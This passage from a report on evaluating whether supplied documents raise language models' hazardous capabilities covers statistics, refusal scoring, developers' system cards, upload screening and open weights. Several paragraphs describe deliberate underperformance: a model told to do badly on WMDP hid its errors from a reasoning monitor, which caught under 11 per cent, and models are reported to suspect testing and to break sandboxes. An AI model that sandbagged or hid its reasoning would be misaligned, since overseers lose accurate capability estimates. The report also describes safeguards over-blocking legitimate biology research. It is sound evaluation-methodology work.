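The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which they may not be if several depend on the same page. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for this dependence. Suppose the 200 questions come in groups of five, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 and the standard error rises to 5.2 points, giving an interval from about 23 to 43. Because all the questions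 concern the same manual, even this wider interval applies only to other questions about the Harrow 40. Estimating the gain for manuals in general would require questions on many manuals.

Standard errors also tend to leave out other sources of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. At that rate, the true standard error for a reported 3.9 would be between 6.5 and 9.7.

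The same paper describes two checks that also apply to tests with documents. One is to compare two batches of answers produced under identical conditions, so any difference between them must be noise. The other is to include a case with a known effect, such as a one-page document containing an invented fact that any competent model should be able to repeat. If the test doesn't detect that gain, its failure to detect other gains is little evidence that they are absent.

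Five conditions also allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one may look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing evaluation results, corrects for every comparison made, including those the user might not have reported. One of its methods, Holm's, starts with the smallest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold.

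The evaluator should also calculate in advance how many questions the test needs. With the same variation as in the Harrow 40 example, 200 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of about 11 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same reliability would take about 950 questions.

### Scoring answers and refusals

Four-option questions keep the example simple and make scoring easy to automate. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that evaluators can learn much more from other kinds of question. Scoring open-ended answers requires a key that lists what a correct answer must contain and where the document says it, and a grader who doesn't know which condition produced the answer.

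Marking content and format separately is worth the extra work. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, 33 to 46 per cent of each model's failed answers had a format error, often alongside other errors.

Refusals need a separate count too. Consider another invented test of 200 questions, this time on a sensitive proxy:

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40 | 150 | 10 |
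| Full documents | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Counting refusals as failures gives an open-book gain of 15 points. If the model would have answered every refused question incorrectly with the documents and correctly without them, the gain would be 10 points. In the opposite case, it would be 45 points. Dropping the refused questions doesn't solve the problem, since a model is likely to refuse the questions closest to the hazard, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. The best remedy is to test a version of the model not trained to refuse, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. Long inputs can also change whether a model refuses, so the evaluator should report refusals for every condition.

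Some apparent refusals are unrelated to safety. Dou and colleagues found that refusals made up 0.3 to 3.3 per cent of each model's failures, and that these answers usually stated that information was missing when it was in the context. A test should count such answers as wrong, because they are reading failures.

### Repeated runs and the order of documents

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller works out the benefit of repetition for questions whose difficulty is evenly spread, from those the model never gets right to those it always does. Averaging K answers per question multiplies the variance of the score by

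(1 + 2/K)/3.

Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of repetitions can reduce it below a third of its single-answer level, because the choice of questions also contributes to the variance. Repeated answers to one question don't count as extra questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) just to make results steadier, because this can change the score itself.

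Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually affects the comparison more than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models had to be about 11 points to be detected with one run each and no pairing, but only 2 to 4 points when results were paired by question and averaged over repeated runs. Pairing may help less in a document test, because the documents change which questions the model gets right.

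The average score applies to a user who accepts the first answer. Some users can check answers and try again, so the evaluator should also report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

The order of the documents can also affect the score, since a model may use a passage better in one position than another. Liu placed the key sentence at a random depth in each trial so that no single position determined the result. With a collection of documents, the evaluator can shuffle the order between runs and use the same orders for every model. A manual has a fixed order, but the evaluator can record where each answer appears and check whether accuracy is lower for answers in the middle or towards the end.

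### How hard the evaluator tried

A score depends on the evaluator's effort as well as on the model. For instance, having GPT-5.1 list a document's rules first raised its score on CL-bench. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* similarly suggests having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem.

The report should state which prompts, tools and reasoning settings the evaluator tried, and how many hours this took. The evaluator should develop these prompts, tools and settings on a separate set of questions, since choosing the best of twenty prompts on the test questions would inflate the score. The evaluator should also put similar effort into each condition. If all the work goes into the open-book prompt, some of the gain will come from better prompting and not from the documents.

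A model might also do worse on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. One possible sign is a score well below chance. On 200 four-option questions, guessing gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a score of 35 would be suspicious. Another sign is a model that handles a harmless manual well but fails on a sensitive proxy of similar length and difficulty. Neither sign is conclusive, because unlearning can also push a score below chance and a sensitive subject may be harder. A model that underperforms consistently would also show neither sign. If fine-tuning on a few related questions raises the score by more than so little training could plausibly teach, that is further evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose.

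### Handling the material safely

It is safest to start with harmless proxies and use sensitive material only if the proxy results do not settle the developer's decision. A test with sensitive material may add little if the model cannot combine three passages of an instrument manual. If the model combines them easily, the developer may decide to add safeguards without running the sensitive test.

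Specialists should review the questions and documents before anyone gives them to a model. They need to consider the collection as a whole, because documents that are harmless separately may be more useful together. A good answer to a sensitive question might organise scattered information better than any of the sources, so it may need stricter protection than the documents. Sending answers to an outside company's model for grading would take them out of the evaluator's control.

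Evaluators should give access to the restricted documents only to people who need them, and should record who uses which ones. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but the collection from which they took their abstracts is available only to researchers who apply for it. Other evaluators can likewise publish the method and the harmless proxy in full, and have independent reviewers examine the restricted part under agreed conditions.

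Public reports should give only aggregate scores for sensitive tests. Results from test versions with parts removed need particular care, because reporting that the score halved without a certain document would show readers which document is worth finding. Aggregate scores make the work harder to check, which is another reason to let independent reviewers see the details.

### What a low score leaves possible

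A small or negative open-book gain applies only to the documents, model, tools and effort used in the test. A user might get better results by choosing better documents, fine-tuning the model or letting an agent search for more documents. A later model may also succeed with the same documents.

The number of questions also limits what a negative result can establish. If a model fails all of 200 independent questions, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

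A gain that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the documents had no effect. An evaluator who wants to claim that they made no practical difference should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and make the claim only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range. In the Harrow 40 example, an estimate of zero with a standard error of 3.9 points would not qualify, because its interval would run from about −8 to 8.

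### Adding human readers

To measure uplift as well, the evaluator can recruit people like the assumed user and randomly assign them to four groups: one with neither the documents nor the model, one with only the documents, one with only the model, and one with both. All four groups get the same harmless tasks and the same amount of time, and graders don't know which group each person was in.

Suppose people with neither the documents nor the model complete 20 per cent of the tasks, those with only the documents 40 per cent, those with only the model 35 per cent, and those with both 65 per cent. The model's uplift is 65 − 40 = 25 points for people who have the documents and 35 − 20 = 15 points for people who don't, so the documents increased the model's contribution by 10 points. If people with only the documents had completed nearly all the tasks, the tasks would have been too easy to reveal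 any uplift, and the evaluator would need a harder proxy.

Participants who have both the documents and the model should be able to put the documents in the model's context window. Some won't do this unless someone shows them how, and whether to train them depends on what kind of user the evaluator has assumed. Testing a separate group of specialists would show whether the model helps people who already understand the documents.

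If each person attempted one task, a trial like this would need about 59 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 25-point uplift. It would need about 670 per group to detect the 10-point difference between the two uplifts, because that difference combines the uncertainty of all four groups. Having each person attempt several tasks reduces these numbers, but the analysis must then treat each person's results as a cluster, as it does with questions about the same page.

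## What do developers, institutes and rules ask for now?

When developers release a leading model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more than a dozen tests in biology and computer security. In many of them, the model received data, program code or web access along with its task. But OpenAI gives no score for the same model on the same task without this material, so readers can't calculate an open-book gain from the card.

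### What GPT-6 Astra had to work with

OpenAI uses two thresholds in biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI also uses the biology results to judge chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

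| Test | What the model received | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| *Biology, High* | | |
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | A laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image | Not stated |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | An altered version of a published procedure and its failed result | Not stated |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | A question with four options | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | An error in an unpublished procedure and its failed result | Not stated |
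| *Biology, Critical* | | |
| Packaging of protein variants | 5,000 sequences with measurements, and Python | Yes |
| Protein function | Measurements for about half of 411 variants | Not stated |
| Virus–host interaction | Not stated in detail | Not stated |
| Evolution over 30 days | Genomes, all observations to date, and analysis software | Not stated |
| *Security* | | |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Source code, a description of the flaw, and the repair | Not stated |
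| ExploitGym (869 tasks) | Source code, a description, and an input that triggers the flaw | No |
| SRE-Bench (262 programs) | Compiled programs without their source code | Not stated |
| Sandbox Bench (22 tasks) | Source code | Not stated |
| Expert-supervised attacks on real software | Source code and research tools | Yes |

OpenAI does not give the length of any of this material in tokens.

The four tests for the High threshold are closer to closed-book tests than the table suggests. The question includes a procedure with an error in it, like the technician's description of fault 17, but the model gets no manual to check it against. Astra scored above OpenAI's threshold on three of the four. The exception was ProtocolQA, where it scored 41.4 per cent, or 45.4 per cent if refusals count as correct, against a threshold of 54. Documents would probably help most on ProtocolQA, because its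 questions come from common published procedures. Someone with the original could paste it in, and the model would only have to find the difference between two texts. Documents would help less on TroubleshootingBench, because its errors depend on things people learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

The material supplied in the tests for the Critical threshold consists of measurements, from which the model has to infer a pattern. Models did especially poorly at this kind of learning in CL-bench. Astra's predictions of protein packaging had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the true values, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The threshold was 0.6, and a simple baseline using an open protein model scored 0.288. Some of Astra's score presumably came from the 5,000 examples and some from biology it had already learned. OpenAI could separate the two by rerunning the test without the measurements,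 or with the measurements attached to the wrong sequences. In the evolution test, the data arrive one day at a time, so a score for each day would show how much each new batch adds.

Evaluators can also supply information by accident. In an older test, the model had to identify which of five protein designs worked, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI gives this as one reason for retiring the test.

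SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI invited to examine Astra, ran the closest thing to a test of learning from papers. In its ReproBAIT test, an agent has to reproduce biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of Astra with little training to refuse reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. This is much harder than looking up an answer in an abstract, because the agent has to turn a description into a working program. However, six tasks is a small sample, and the result does not show how well a person with the same papers would have done.

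In security, ExploitBench gives the agent about as much information as the highest level of CyberGym, including the patch for the flaw. Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described in the documents, then recalled a different published flaw from its training and exploited that one. A model can therefore score well on a test with supplied documents by using knowledge from training. OpenAI then built a second test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff.

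For the attacks on real software, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or direct its research. OpenAI notes that people who use agents for this work normally do both. The test therefore measures what Astra can do for a user with no expertise to contribute, and a specialist with good notes might get further. OpenAI describes all its capability evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

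### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic also divides biological and chemical capabilities by whether the threat is new. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern existing weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Supplied documents should matter differently for the two. Someone has already worked out how to make an existing weapon, so at least part of that knowledge may be written down. To devise a novel weapon, a model would have to combine what it read with ideas of its own.

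Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 seems better at reading than at this further step. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature, yet it cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were.

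These time savings are opinions, because no group did the same work without the model. The weakness is still informative, because a test that supplies a manual and asks for the right repair would not reveal it. In such a test, the evaluator has already decided which document matters. Tests of whether a model can help experts need collections in which most papers only seem relevant.

### A search tool in Meta's tests

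At least one developer has compared scores with and without documents. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. One of its tests, LitQA2, has 199 questions whose answers usually require a particular scientific paper. Meta asked the questions once with no other material and once with a search tool that held all the relevant papers, allowing the model up to five calls to the tool. The tool raised scores "dramatically", in Meta's words, for Code World Model and for the three open models Meta compared it with. LitQA2 was the only task in its group on which any model matched or beat human experts.

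Meta's hazardous questions came without such a tool. Code World Model scored below all three of the other models on the two scientific parts of WMDP:

| Part of WMDP | Code World Model (%) | Three other open models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 78.1 | 83.2–86.4 |
| Chemistry | 64.6 | 65.9–76.5 |
| Security | 63.6 | 61.4–70.5 |

Meta concluded from these and other tests that releasing Code World Model's weights was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. That conclusion depends on how the model ranks against others, and supplying documents might change the ranking. Meta's results are somewhat reassuring, because Code World Model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder on LitQA2 with the search tool. But Meta also warns that good tools can hide differences between models.

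In one security test, Meta gave each agent details of the target and the result of each step it failed. Even with this information, none of the four models fully took over any of the ten target machines.

Meta's testing did not cover tasks longer than the model's context window. It also excluded malicious fine-tuning, because Meta assumed that a typical misuser is not an expert in developing language models. That assumption would not be a reason to exclude supplied documents, since pasting in a paper does not require that expertise.

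OpenAI made the opposite assumption in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, and for biology they trained it with a web browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. Because browsing was part of the training, the scores reflect both what the model had stored and what it could find. This suits a decision about release, since a real attacker would use both. An evaluator would have to test the same fine-tuned model without the browser to find out what browsing contributed.

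### What guidance asks of evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that also matches what likely misusers could do to bring out a model's abilities. Developers should also test the model with tools that match those in actual use. By this standard, a test that supplies no documents falls short if a plausible misuser could download twenty relevant papers.

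The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly asks developers, in its draft guidance on misuse, to describe likely misusers before they measure the risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, advises evaluators to distinguish failures that reflect a real limit from those that a little more work would fix. Many failures in closed-book tests may be of the second kind, since a user who has the missing document can supply it in seconds.

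Such principles leave the evaluator a lot of discretion, so readers need to know what the evaluator did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. A framework like this could require developers to list the documents supplied with each test, their length in tokens, whether search was available, and the score without the documents. This would add little work beyond running the test again without the documents, and it would fill most of the gaps in the table of Astra's tests.

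Developers also need to explain how they count refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly, or 63.3 per cent. To get an upper bound, OpenAI counts refusals and incomplete answers given for safety reasons as correct, which raises the score to 54 questions, or 90 per cent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. Leaving out those 16 questions here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. The threshold is 80 per cent, so the model scores below it if refusals count as wrong and above it under either of the other methods.

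Even careful elicitation assumes that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform on purpose, not that it tends to. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 say more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspect they are being tested. A model that recognises a harmless proxy as a test might respond differently to the real task.

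### When an open-book gain changes a decision

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least T on a test. Supplying documents changes that decision only if

S(W, ∅) < T ≤ S(W, D).

The strongest models often don't meet the first half of this condition. OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology, and Anthropic already applies its expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5. A large open-book gain on the same tests would not change either classification. Such a gain could matter a great deal for a smaller model that falls just below the threshold without documents, a model with filtered training data, or a strong model approaching the next threshold.

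The condition also requires a clear T, which developers do not always provide. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what result would have changed the decision. OpenAI publishes numbers for its Critical tests, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but calls them preliminary and says they are difficult to set. If those experts had in mind a user without special documents, the same numbers may not suit a test that supplies such documents.

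If supplied documents greatly improve a filtered model's hazardous capabilities, the developer could claim safety only against users who lack such documents. It would need another safeguard against users who have them.

### Checking what users upload

One such protection is to screen the documents. A company that hosts a model can run a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, on everything a user supplies. The check would also have to cover pages an agent finds itself, because otherwise a user could send a link instead of a file.

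Almost everyone who uploads a biology paper has a good reason, so most of the uploads a classifier flags are likely to be harmless. Suppose users submit a million collections of technical documents a month, 100 of them with harmful aims. A classifier that flags 95 per cent of the harmful collections and 1 per cent of the others would flag 95 harmful collections and about 10,000 harmless ones. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless collections, there would still be about ten false alarms for every harmful collection caught.

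Long collections make false alarms more likely. If a harmless paper has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off the classifier, and the chances are independent, a researcher who uploads 200 papers has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Blocking the whole request because of one paper would therefore penalise the people who make most use of long context windows. A developer could instead withhold only the flagged paper, or check whether the answer contains anything dangerous, though harmful details might then get through in pieces.

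Existing safeguards already restrict legitimate research. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5, to answer. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic also acknowledges in its card for Opus 5.5 that it is temporarily accepting a wider safety margin in security while it works to reduce false alarms.

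The substitution also creates a problem for outside evaluators, because anyone who runs a biology test on the public version of Fable 5.2 may be grading answers from both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5. If adding documents makes a block more likely, the open-book score could fall simply because Opus 5 wrote more of the answers.

### Access for trusted users

Developers have tried to make safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate research by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, through separate programmes for life sciences and computer security. OpenAI has a similar programme for security, and has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

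These programmes change which requests the model will fulfil for a particular user. O'Brien and colleagues propose reserving a sensitive library for trusted users, which would instead add to the information the model can use when answering them.

The library's host could record which documents each answer used, withdraw a document at any time, and give a researcher only the documents a project requires. But the library would also be a valuable target for thieves, and a trusted user could copy passages out of the model's answers. Verification is also a burden, especially for students, small laboratories and independent researchers, who may have no organisation to vouch for them.

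### Published weights

All of these controls require the developer to run the model, as the developers of most new leading models do. TecAdmin lists eight leading models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026, and nobody outside those companies can download any of them. If a test later reveals a large open-book gain, the company can add a check on uploads or limit access within days.

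Users can remove any classifier that comes with a model whose weights are published, so the developer can only build protection into the weights before release (as with circuit breaking), publish a weaker model, or keep the weights private. The open-book test therefore has to come before release and leave enough margin for the better search tools and larger collections users will have a year later.

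Meta's question, whether a release adds to what people can already download, still makes sense for documents. If W is the new model and V is the best existing open model, the added capability is

S(W, D) − S(V, D).

If the new model scores 64 per cent without documents and the existing one scores 66, the release appears to add nothing. But if the new model scores 85 per cent and the existing one 75 when both have the same papers, the release adds 10 points for anyone who has those papers. The comparison can also favour release, since a new model with a high open-book score adds little if people can already download one that scores as high. It is less reassuring when several developers rely on it in turn, because each release raises the baseline for the next.
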